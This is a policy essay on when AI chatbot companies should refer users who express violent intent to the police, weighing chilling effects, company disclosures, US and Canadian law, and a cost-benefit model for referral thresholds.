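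People also seem to tell software things they won't tell a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. A chatbot user who learns that employees may read his messages may disclose less, as these patients did by telephone.

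*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a background paper for a workshop with AI companies and clinicians, reports that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear being committed to a psychiatric hospital against their will. It also quotes OpenAI's August 2025 statement that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy removes one reason for suicidal users to stay silent, but only if they know about it and understand how it separates self-harm from threats to others. A man who writes that he wants to die and take his boss with him fits both categories. Such users matter a great deal here because a third of the shooters in the FBI's study had been suicidal in the year before their attack.

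None of these clinical studies is about violence towards others. Fear of being reported could have a stronger effect on violent users, because they risk arrest as well as hospitalisation, or a weaker one, because many people who type something violent don't mean it and may not expect anyone to take it seriously. The studies also recruited people who had concealed something or were taking part in research, so their percentages don't show how many people in general would stop confiding.

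### The Tarasoff ruling

The best-known attempt to measure how reporting affects violence concerns therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Poddar stopped seeing the psychologist. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

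Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to warn potential victims. In 1976 it widened this into a duty to take reasonable care to protect them, which a therapist might meet by warning the victim, telling the police or having the patient hospitalised. According to *Back to the Past in California*, people often mistook this for a duty to warn, later decisions in the state made it one, and a new law then restored the duty to protect. The difference matters to patients because a therapist can sometimes protect the victim by treating the patient more intensively, without telling anyone outside the treatment.

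Many other states adopted some version of the duty, at different times and in different forms. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate the duty's effect on homicide. His fixed-effects model compares the change in the homicide rate in states that had introduced a duty with the change over the same years in states that had not. This cancels out permanent differences between states and changes that affect the whole country equally. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 (presumably per 100,000 people).

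His explanation is that some patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence because they know their therapist would have to warn someone. He reports that the result held up under different versions of the model and in falsification tests, which check for an effect where there should be none. In his dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), he also separately analyzed killings by people who knew the victim and manslaughter.

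There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. If the estimate is right, the law caused about one in 21 homicides in the states with a mandatory duty. That seems high, because many homicides are committed in sudden fights or robberies by people who would never have seen a therapist. US homicide rates also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, at different times in different states. If states that were about to see a rise were more likely to adopt the duty, the model would wrongly count that rise as an effect of the law. Econometricians have since found that models of this kind can be biased when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

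Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show that patients confided less. Therapists might have turned away patients who seemed dangerous, or stopped asking about violence so that they would have nothing to report. An AI company could react similarly by training its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions violence.

Still, a much smaller effect would be enough to matter for chatbots. At the US homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000, a population of 1.2 billion users would have about 61,000 homicides a year. If fear of reporting raised that number by 0.1%, a fiftieth of Edwards' estimate, about 61 more people would die each year. OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year, so one in every 13 would have to prevent a killing to offset those deaths. A survey of a few hundred people could not detect an effect that small. The true effect could be zero, because chatbots may prevent very few killings.

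### Behaviour under surveillance

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, about the agency's internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the disclosures. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Both studies are valuable because they measured actual behavior instead of asking people what they would do.

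But looking something up is different from confiding in someone. A student who was mildly curious about al-Qaeda could easily skip the article, whereas a man who can't stop thinking about killing his brother has a stronger need to tell somebody. The disclosures also concerned secret government surveillance, while a chatbot company can publish its rules and say how rarely it applies them. Traffic figures don't show whether any of the people who stayed away were dangerous, though nearly all of them must have been harmless.

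Pupils whose schools monitor their writing are in a situation more like that of chatbot users. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021) reports that six in ten pupils who knew their school used such software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because of it. Eighty percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. In the organisation's follow-up, *Hidden Harms* (2022), about half of students were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew someone was monitoring them.

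These figures probably overstate the change in behaviour. Pupils can easily agree with a ready-made statement that monitoring makes them hold back, and some may never have wanted to share their true thoughts on a school laptop. In Vancouver, Washington, the software still produced alerts on one in ten pupils within a year. We don't know how many it would have produced if the pupils had thought nobody was watching.

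### Why many people may keep writing

A reporting rule can't discourage people from confiding if they have never heard of it. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 found that only 25% knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats. Forty-three percent knew none of the six facts it asked about, one of which was that employees can review conversations. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy and offers a private chat service, so it benefits from alarming results, but its finding that people know little is plausible. Even fewer people may know about voluntary referrals, which companies have publicised only recently.

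People who worry about privacy often confide in chatbots anyway. The ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey tended to disagree that their chats would stay private, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 27% had used it for mental health support. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) argues that disclaimers do little to stop people from sharing sensitive information with chatbots. Users who ignore a warning that a chatbot is not a therapist may also ignore a warning that their chats could be reported to the police.

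Some people confide only in a chatbot. About one US adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center (2026). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* estimates that 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had used one for mental health advice by 2025, and that most of them had told nobody. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Someone like her might keep writing despite a reporting rule because she confides in nobody else, but if she stopped, nobody would know about her suicidal thoughts.

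Public opinion is fairly favourable to reporting. The Logic (2026), a Canadian news site, found that 77% of subscribers who answered its survey wanted to require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, although nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. These subscribers aren't typical Canadians. In a poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), 32% of Canadians said companies should have to report "potentially illegal" user activity, and 45% said only illegal activity. A rule limited to illegal activity could exclude many of the cases that worry reviewers most, since violent talk alone is usually legal. People can also support reporting dangerous strangers and still become more careful about what they type themselves.

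Silence could also save lives in some cases. If a would-be attacker is afraid to ask ChatGPT when a building is busiest or which explosive he can buy, he has to find out another way, and may make mistakes or give up. But the police lose a warning, and he may switch to a chatbot that runs on his own computer, which can help him without the risk of a report. Publicity about referrals probably deters impulsive and careless people more than careful planners, but the woman in Florida and the man near Seoul both made violent threats in messages to Claude months after the news about Tumbler Ridge. Their cases show that some people keep writing, but arrest reports can't show how many stopped.

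### An experiment on a live service

A company with hundreds of millions of users could measure the chilling effect directly by randomly varying what users see about its existing reporting rules. The rules themselves should stay the same for everyone, because it would be wrong to vary whether the company reports credible threats.

One group would see a short, clear notice that employees may read flagged conversations and report serious threats to the police. A second would see the same notice with examples of what the company doesn't report, such as fiction, angry outbursts and thoughts of suicide. Comparing the two would test whether users hold back because of the rule itself or because, like some therapy clients, they imagine it is stricter than it is. A third group would see an equally long notice about something unrelated, to separate the effect of the message from the annoyance of reading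 a notice. Everyone could still read the rules in the usual place.

The main outcome would be the share of users in each group who express violent thoughts over the following months. Researchers should also count how many keep talking after the chatbot tries to calm them down, how many accept a suggestion to contact someone, and how many stop using the service. Conversations about depression or abuse should be a separate outcome, because people with no violent thoughts may also confide less. Outside researchers could analyse the totals without reading any chats.

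Suppose one user in 1,000 expresses violent thoughts in the period studied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a tenth in that rate, the company would need about 1.5 million people in each group, which a service the size of ChatGPT could easily provide. Users with a credible plan for a mass attack are much rarer, at one in 120,000 in the earlier example, so the same test would need about 180 million people in each group. Even the largest company would therefore struggle to learn whether the most dangerous users confide less, and an experiment that counted actual attacks would have no realistic chance of detecting a change.

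Flags could also fall because people used vaguer language while still confiding. An anonymous survey asking some users in each group whether they had held anything back would help distinguish the two explanations. Both groups would see the same news, so the experiment would measure the effect of a notice rather than of a widely reported arrest. To study arrests, a company could compare conversations before and after the news broke in places with a lot of coverage and places with little. Tumbler Ridge would be a poor choice for this because the shooting itself probably led many people to write about shootings.

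If the clear notice reduced talk of violence by less than 1%, companies would have little excuse for keeping their rules obscure. If it reduced such talk by a third, but the version with examples hardly reduced it, the best remedy would be to explain the threshold better. If both versions greatly reduced it, a company would have to count the lost conversations as a harm of every referral policy it considered, including its current one.

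## What company policies and laws require before a referral

OpenAI's documents give two different standards for when it may report a ChatGPT user to the police. Its April post on community safety requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026, lets it share a user's data with the authorities for much broader reasons, including protecting its own property. US law allows companies to report threats of violence but does not require them to.

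### Eight conditions for a referral

Cheon and colleagues tried to work out when a referral is justified, then examined how much six US companies disclose about their rules. They began with contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. For example, patients expect a doctor to discuss their illness with a specialist, but not with their employer.

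Chatbots are too new to have settled norms, so Cheon and colleagues chose a protective one, under which a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They present this as a value judgment, not a finding about what users expect. They accept that companies scan and review chats to prevent abuse, as long as they disclose how they do it.

Eight proposed criteria for justifying a referral to the police draw on existing rules for passing on information from counselling, online posts and private messages. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. A company may depart from a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. Meeting a recommended criterion protects users better but isn't necessary.

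| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgment | Does a person decide, based on facts in the conversation, and has the company published which facts count? | Required |
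| Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company disclose what kinds of information it hands over, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control the use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure, and tell the user about the referral once the danger has passed? | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

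How strictly each criterion applies depends partly on three sets of US rules, which cover communications companies, health care and California's psychotherapists. All three require the harm to be serious, so severity is a required criterion. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive.

Imminence is the exception to this method. All three sets of rules require it in some form, but Cheon and colleagues made it a presumptive requirement, because a strict one would prevent a company from referring a user who describes getting a weapon and scouting a building but gives no date. They would let a company refer such a user if his means and preparations are concrete, and if a person has confirmed that he intends to attack and could realistically do so.

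The exception fits what we know about attackers better than a strict imminence requirement does. In the FBI's study, most of the shooters whose planning the researchers could date had planned for at least a week. But the exception may be hard to apply. An employee who sees only the chat can confirm what the user says about his plans, but not whether the rifle exists or whether he could carry them out. It also isn't clear that Van Rootselaar would have met the test, because OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about whether her chats showed planning.

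None of the eight criteria concerns accuracy. A company could meet all of them and still send the police mostly to harmless people, as long as it had published its own criteria and an employee had sincerely believed each threat.

### What six companies publish

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and rules for government requests. They left out the criterion on later use, which only the state can meet, and split notice into notice before and after a referral. That gave eight judgments for each company, or 48 in all.

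| Company | Grounds for disclosure in its documents | Says a person decides | Limits police referrals to risks to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No | No |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No | No |
| Meta | A list of situations that includes emergencies, fraud and protecting its property | No | No |
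| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against Microsoft, its employees or its customers | No | No |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property and personal safety | No | No |

OpenAI was the only company that limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and the only one to say that people decide whether to make one. Meta, xAI and Google say that employees may read conversations, but they don't say that anyone must read one before a referral. Google and xAI reserve only a general right to disclose information and don't name the police as a recipient.

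No company says that the target must be identifiable, and none says which facts decide a referral. None says it tells users after referring them, although five have a policy of notifying users about government requests for their data. Users are therefore more likely to learn that the police asked for their chats than that the company volunteered them. Google promises to notify users about an emergency request once it learns the emergency is over, and companies could do the same for their own referrals.

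Only Microsoft says it limits how much it hands over, and it doesn't explain what it means by "limited information." Anthropic's terms let it report what users type and what Claude answers, among other things, and state no limit. Sending less protects the user's privacy, but it can also mislead the police. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer complained that OpenAI had handed over what his client typed without ChatGPT's replies. A referral should include enough of the conversation to show whether the user was serious, even if that means sending more.

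The favourable result for OpenAI depends on which of its documents takes precedence. At first, all three evaluators thought that broad sharing provisions defined what companies could refer. They then agreed that a provision written specifically for referrals takes precedence over a general one, and rejudged seven of the 48 points. OpenAI has a narrow policy under that rule, but no company has one if the general provisions take precedence.

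The safety notice is probably the better guide to what OpenAI does, since the company's letter to the Canadian government described much the same test. But the privacy policy lets OpenAI share data with the authorities if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its rules, so a user referred for something less than an imminent threat might struggle to show that the company had broken a promise. Cheon and colleagues suggest the easy remedy of adding a sentence to the privacy policy saying that referrals follow the safety notice.

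All three evaluators agreed on 40 of the 48 points in the first round and 41 (85%) in the final one. They split two to one on the other seven, which concerned severity, advance notice and how much information companies hand over. They agreed about every company on imminence, targets, who decides, recipients and notice after a referral, so most of the main findings don't depend on a split vote. But the evaluators also wrote the study and followed the same guidelines. As they acknowledge, their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right.

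The study covers what companies publish, and their practice may be better or worse. Anthropic's staff read the Florida woman's messages before they reported her, even though its documents don't promise human review. Anthropic could therefore stop that review without changing its policy. Published rules can also lag behind the rules a company uses. OpenAI's looser criteria became public through its letter to Canada and then appeared in the April post, but they were never added to the privacy policy.

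### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from voluntarily disclosing the contents. The police usually need a warrant to get them. But a company may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may disclose only the messages that relate to the emergency. A separate exception lets a company protect its own rights or property, which might cover a threat to bomb its headquarters.

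The emergency exception doesn't oblige a company to tell anyone, and the duty to report child abuse images doesn't extend to threats of violence.

It is doubtful that the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services like email, where a company handles messages between people, whereas a chatbot user writes to the company's own software. Judge Corley found in December that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and Cheon and colleagues leave the question open. If the Act doesn't apply, AI companies can still refer users, because they don't need an exception to its ban on disclosure. Their own policies would then be one of the main limits on what they may disclose, and vague wording in those policies would matter more.

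The other two sets of rules that Cheon and colleagues use for comparison apply to professionals with a duty of confidentiality. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets health care providers warn someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, including the person at risk. In California, one rule permits psychotherapists to disclose such a threat, and another, which grew out of the Tarasoff ruling, sets out when they have a duty to protect the victim.

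| Rule | Harm | Must be imminent | Needs an identifiable victim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, emergencies | Death or serious physical injury | In effect, because disclosure can't wait | No | Permits disclosure |
| HIPAA | Serious threat to health or safety | Yes | No | Permits disclosure |
| California, disclosure by therapists | Serious threat to health or safety | Yes | Yes | Permits disclosure |
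| California, duty to protect | Serious threat of physical violence | No | Yes | Requires reasonable steps to protect the victim |

These rules don't bind ordinary chatbot companies, but they show that copying the therapists' duty would not have solved the problem in Tumbler Ridge. Van Rootselaar seems not to have named a victim in June 2025. If the chat logs confirm that, a California therapist who heard the same things from a patient might have had no duty to protect anyone.

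Once the police obtain a user's conversation with an AI system, prosecutors may also use it to punish the user. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge first review any plan to punish someone for the conversation itself. They model this on a federal law that keeps addiction treatment records out of criminal cases against the patient unless the patient consents or a court orders otherwise. Prosecutors could still use the conversation in the ordinary way as evidence of another crime.

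The proposal is relevant to the Florida woman, whom prosecutors charged over what she wrote to Claude. Some laws against threats apply only if the accused communicated the threat to another person or wrote it where another person could see it. Courts will have to decide whether writing to an AI meets that condition. Clearly telling users that employees may read their chats could even hurt them, because a prosecutor could more easily argue that they knew someone might see the threat.

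### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, on 10 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, 2026). It would impose duties on social media and chatbot companies and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge attack, Owen and Hayes had urged the responsible minister, Marc Miller, to include chatbots in the planned law (*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, 2026).

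The bill has not become law. Miller appeared before the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December, shortly before the law professor Michael Geist, who describes the hearing in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca expects amendments (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026), so the provisions described here may be changed or dropped.

The bill's crisis rule covers users who express suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user interact with a person. The first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada does not require the company to tell the police.

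A false alarm under this rule would usually only interrupt the user's chat. That may annoy a novelist writing a violent scene, but it is far milder than a police visit. However, a user who is serious about a threat can ignore the crisis line, and nobody else will know about the threat.

Another part of the bill would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. The Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner before issuing them. The bill does not list following the guidelines among chatbot companies' duties, though a court might still consider them in a lawsuit against a company that ignored them.

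How many harmless people companies report will depend on how the Commission interprets that phrase, because suspecting a risk is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's requirement of an imminent and credible risk. In the earlier example of 1.2 billion users, an employee passed on 81 future attackers and 12,000 harmless people to the investigators. A reviewer could reasonably suspect some risk in many of those 12,000 chats. If the guidelines told companies to report everyone at that stage, fewer than 1% of referrals would be of future attackers. The Commission could instead set out narrower circumstances for reporting, such as evidence of preparations.

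Companies would also have to file digital safety plans with the Commission. Each plan would state the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any", so a company could report that it has none. The plan would also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances of each notification.

The published version of the plan must leave out the circumstances of every notification and anything else about it that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Independent researchers accredited by the Commission could not obtain the circumstances from companies either. The bill also does not require companies to disclose how many users their software flagged for violence or what the police found, although the Commission could require more information by regulation. The plans would therefore show how many people each company had reported, but not how often those reports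 were right.

The bill explicitly doesn't require companies to search their services for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless something recognises that intention. The chatbot could do this as it answers, without marking the account for employees, but a company worried about penalties might prefer a separate detector. The bill exempts private messages between people on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a regulated chatbot.

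Much of the rest remains undecided. The chatbot rules would apply to systems that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship and have at least a minimum number of users, which later regulations would set. Geist (2026) argues in *Everything All At Once* that the definition would cover any general assistant with a memory, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Cheng (2026) reported for Reuters that academics and legal experts feared loopholes and a long delay before the law had any effect.

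Geist also points out that the bill's duties follow laws in California and New York. Those laws concern companion chatbots, which are meant to act as a friend or partner. The laws' crisis rules require referring users to help if they are at risk of suicide or self-harm, but don't require reporting them to the police. Canada's rule also covers users who may hurt someone else.

### Who wants a duty to report

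British Columbia Premier David Eby backed a consistent national threshold for AI companies' reports soon after the attack (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). When Bill C-34 appeared, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called it a promising step that fell short of "a clear national reporting threshold" (Government of B.C., 2026). She wants platforms to face enforceable expectations on reporting "credible threats of violence or plans for harm" because she thinks self-regulation isn't keeping people safe. In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

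Sharma is right that a company shouldn't decide alone which threats the police hear about. A national threshold would also apply the same rule to users in Canada whichever chatbot they used. The threshold wouldn't have to be low, but her description of it doesn't mention imminence, so it seems broader than OpenAI's test. A plan that might take a year to carry out could qualify.

In the United States, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December. Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the prosecutors want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. The option of a crisis team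 matters because some users need mental health care more than a police response. These requests are not a proposed law.

The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of telling the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible, so the complaint is fair only for plans that don't meet that test. The prosecutors also want a chatbot to enter a crisis mode when someone interested in guns shows violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user then says he is role-playing. This would stop an attacker from getting help by calling his plan a story, but it would also restrict some novelists who really are writing fiction.

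Cheon and colleagues summarise a proposal by Lior to give AI companies a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on the Tarasoff ruling. Courts would apply the duty case by case, which would leave room for judgment and might let a company warn the person in danger instead of calling the police. But companies would learn what the duty required mostly from lawsuits after attacks, so a cautious company might over-report, as some already do with abuse images.

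Cheon and colleagues want police referrals to be a rare exception. For less urgent concerns, they prefer warnings, account restrictions and suggestions of counselling. They think the company should bear the burden of unclear rules, since it sends private conversations to the police. Companies may reasonably answer that they can't list every danger in advance, and that a detailed list would show a careful attacker what to avoid writing. Cheon and colleagues ask only for the facts that decide a referral, not the detection algorithm. This would give an attacker less to work with, but someone who knew that a date and a weapon would count against him could still leave them out.

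Two other proposals in their review show that a legal duty can be combined with safeguards for users. De Mello Barreto accepts that a law might require companies to monitor and report misuse of AI, but would limit what data they collect and how anyone uses it, and would add legal process and independent oversight. Christakis objects that companies make these decisions privately and on a large scale, under an emergency rule written for email, while their criteria, numbers and error rates remain largely unknown. OpenAI has reported more than 200 referrals in a quarter, which addresses only a small part of that objection.

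Geist opposes mandatory reporting because he thinks it would undermine privacy and encourage companies to monitor their users. He prefers a law that makes companies disclose their policies, and he welcomes Bill C-34 because it does this. Under the bill, a review after five years would consider whether to make companies notify the police. But if the reviewers knew only how many reports companies had made, and not what came of them, they could not tell whether requiring reports would catch more attackers.

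Some critics think even Bill C-34 goes too far. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor Canadians' chats more closely and disclose more of them to the police. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, carries the article on its website.

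The first half of that prediction is more convincing than the second. A company has a strong reason to watch for users who say they want to kill someone, because failing to interrupt them could break the law, but the crisis rule doesn't require it to call the police. Still, a company that detected a threat but didn't report it would look terrible after an attack, so closer monitoring could lead to more referrals even if the law doesn't require them.

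A legal duty would also raise constitutional questions. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. The protection against searches restricts only the state, but if a law made companies search private chats for the police, a court might well treat the search as the state's own. The government would then have to justify reading millions of harmless conversations to find a few dangerous ones.

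## How a referral threshold could be set and audited

OpenAI refers users who pose an "imminent and credible" risk, and Canada's bill would have a regulator advise companies on cases with "reasonable grounds to suspect" one. Neither phrase specifies a probability. To set a numerical threshold, someone has to decide how bad a mistaken referral is compared with an attack and estimate how often the police would stop the attack.

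### Weighing false alarms against attacks

Suppose a reviewer thinks a user will carry out an attack with probability *p*. If the user is harmless, a referral does harm *c*. If he is a real attacker, it gives the police a chance *e* of preventing an attack that would do harm *L*. On average, the referral does (1 − *p*) × *c* of harm and prevents *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worth making when

*p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

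Rearranging this gives the threshold as odds:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c* / (*e* × *L*)

If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, an attack counts as 1,000, and a referral has a 20% chance of preventing a real attack, the threshold odds are 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 1 to 200. The company should therefore refer anyone who is more than about 0.5% likely to attack. If it referred only people exactly at this threshold, it would report 200 harmless people for every real attacker. The police would stop one in five of those attackers, so there would be 1,000 false alarms for each attack prevented.

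Whether that is too many depends on what a false alarm involves. If an attack kills eight people, as in Tumbler Ridge, these values treat 125 false alarms as equal to one death, if we ignore the injured. That seems to give false alarms far too much weight if each one means a short visit from two polite officers. It seems more reasonable if some of the 125 people are innocent and spend 54 days in custody, as the Brazilian farmer did.

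Counting only deaths would justify a much lower threshold. Even if one mistaken referral in 600 ended in a fatal police shooting, an attack that killed eight people would cause 4,800 times as many deaths as the average false alarm. Anyone who uses a ratio of 1,000 is therefore giving a lot of weight to the fear, arrests, lost jobs and lost privacy that false alarms cause.

The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumptions.

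| Assumptions | *c* | *e* | *L* | False alarms accepted per real attacker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Police prevent one attack in 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 2% |
| Chilling effects add 4 to the harm of each false alarm | 5 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Both of these changes | 5 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| Police prevent half of attacks, and an attack counts for more | 1 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.02% |

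People who want a low threshold tend to assume that the police would act effectively on a referral. Premier Eby said it "looks like" OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the killings in Tumbler Ridge (The Canadian Press, 2026). Law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, is more cautious, because police had already made several mental-health calls to Van Rootselaar's home and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, which the lawful owner petitioned to get back.

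A report about her chats might have persuaded the police to keep the guns, or even led them to someone else. *The chatbot murder guide* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026, reposted from Al Jazeera) says that US authorities charged a man in Washington State on 14 October with conspiring with her to plan the attack. We can't determine *e* from one case, and it is probably the number in the formula we know least about.

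Chilling effects justify a higher threshold only if they grow with the number of referrals. If users hold back simply because the company has a reporting policy, the harm is the same whether the company refers 200 people or 400. That harm is then a reason not to have the policy at all, but it doesn't affect where the threshold should be set.

The formula also explains why imminence matters. When an attack is months away, a company can wait to see whether the user buys a gun or loses interest, and better evidence makes both kinds of mistake less likely. Waiting is much riskier when the user might attack tomorrow. But a company that has banned a user learns nothing more by waiting, so it should decide about a referral when it decides about the ban.

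A threat to one person needs a separate calculation. If killing one person counts as 125 and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 4%. But killings of a partner or relative are far more common than massacres, so more users will reach that threshold. The police may also find it easier to protect a named woman than an unnamed school, which would raise *e* and lower the threshold again.

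### From a probability to a rule

No reviewer can tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.05% one by reading a chat. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the Grenada Chronicle article that current models cannot "reliably" determine whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. Diab doubts that companies can either, because they see only fragments of language without the person's history. These objections apply to the estimate of *p*, not to any particular threshold, but they mean that few chats could justifiably be rated even 0.5%. To reach 0.5% from starting odds of 1 to 12 million, the evidence would have to be 60,000 times as common among attackers as among harmless users.

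Reviewers could more practically estimate the chance that the user has a credible plan. Under the earlier assumption that one planner in 100 attacks, a 0.5% chance of an attack corresponds to a 50% chance of a credible plan, so reviewers could ask whether the user is more likely than not to have one. Experts can argue sensibly about that question, and the police can sometimes check the answer. But if one planner in ten attacks, the same threshold corresponds to only a 5% chance of a plan, so this approach also depends on a number nobody has measured, the share of planners who attack.

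Legal wording won't remove the difficulty of setting a threshold. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told The Canadian Press that a reporting rule is "really hard" to write without knock-on effects. CKOM reported that she also thought a legal baseline probably wouldn't "differ very much", apparently from the test OpenAI already used. If so, a law could adopt the word "credible" while companies went on applying it with thresholds of 0.1% or 10%. A regulator could check how companies apply the word by giving them all the same 50 invented cases and comparing which ones each would refer.

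The threshold applies to the weakest case that a company refers to the police. A company that is right about 10% of its referrals overall may still be referring many people who have almost no chance of attacking anyone.

### Lower thresholds for milder steps

A crisis-line message needs much weaker evidence than a referral because a mistaken one does much less harm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the fullest list of OpenAI's October 2026 measures, which already have several levels. They include ending chats, pausing accounts and banning users. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, OpenAI will also make ChatGPT more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Since July, the company has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

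The same formula can set a threshold for each step. In the next table, the harm of an attack is still 1,000, but the other values are guesses chosen to show how the method works.

| Step | Harm if mistaken (*c*) | Chance of preventing an attack (*e*) | Take the step if the chance of an attack exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious answer | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Crisis resources | 0.0002 | 0.5% | 1 in 25,000 |
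| End the chat | 0.002 | 0.5% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Alert a trusted contact | 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ban the account | 0.05 | 2% | 1 in 400 |
| Refer to the police | 1 | 20% | 1 in 200 |

In the earlier screening example, a flagged user had about a 1 in 13,300 chance of being an attacker. Given these values, a flag alone justifies answering more cautiously and offering a crisis line, but not ending the chat. To justify ending chats, the software would have to be about five times as selective.

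The ban has a higher threshold than the alert, even though a mistaken ban does less harm, because a ban prevents so little. Van Rootselaar opened another account after being banned. A company may have other reasons for a ban, such as refusing to help someone who breaks its rules. The table also doesn't account for the chance that a would-be attacker never named a contact to alert. OpenAI announced its trusted-contact feature for adults who need support, and someone who signs up for that reason is unlikely to be planning a murder at the time.

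Each row compares a step with doing nothing. But a company that has already decided to ban someone should count only the additional attacks that a referral would prevent. Some steps can also make others less effective. For example, ending a chat may push an angry user to another chatbot, where the first company won't see him get worse.

Cheon and colleagues, who prefer milder steps for less urgent concerns, accept that a user may carry on with his plan elsewhere after a company blocks his account. A company should therefore test what its milder steps achieve, for example by randomly varying the wording of its crisis message and comparing how many users accept help. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's post does not define "warning signs" or give the number of chats or accounts the new measures have affected.

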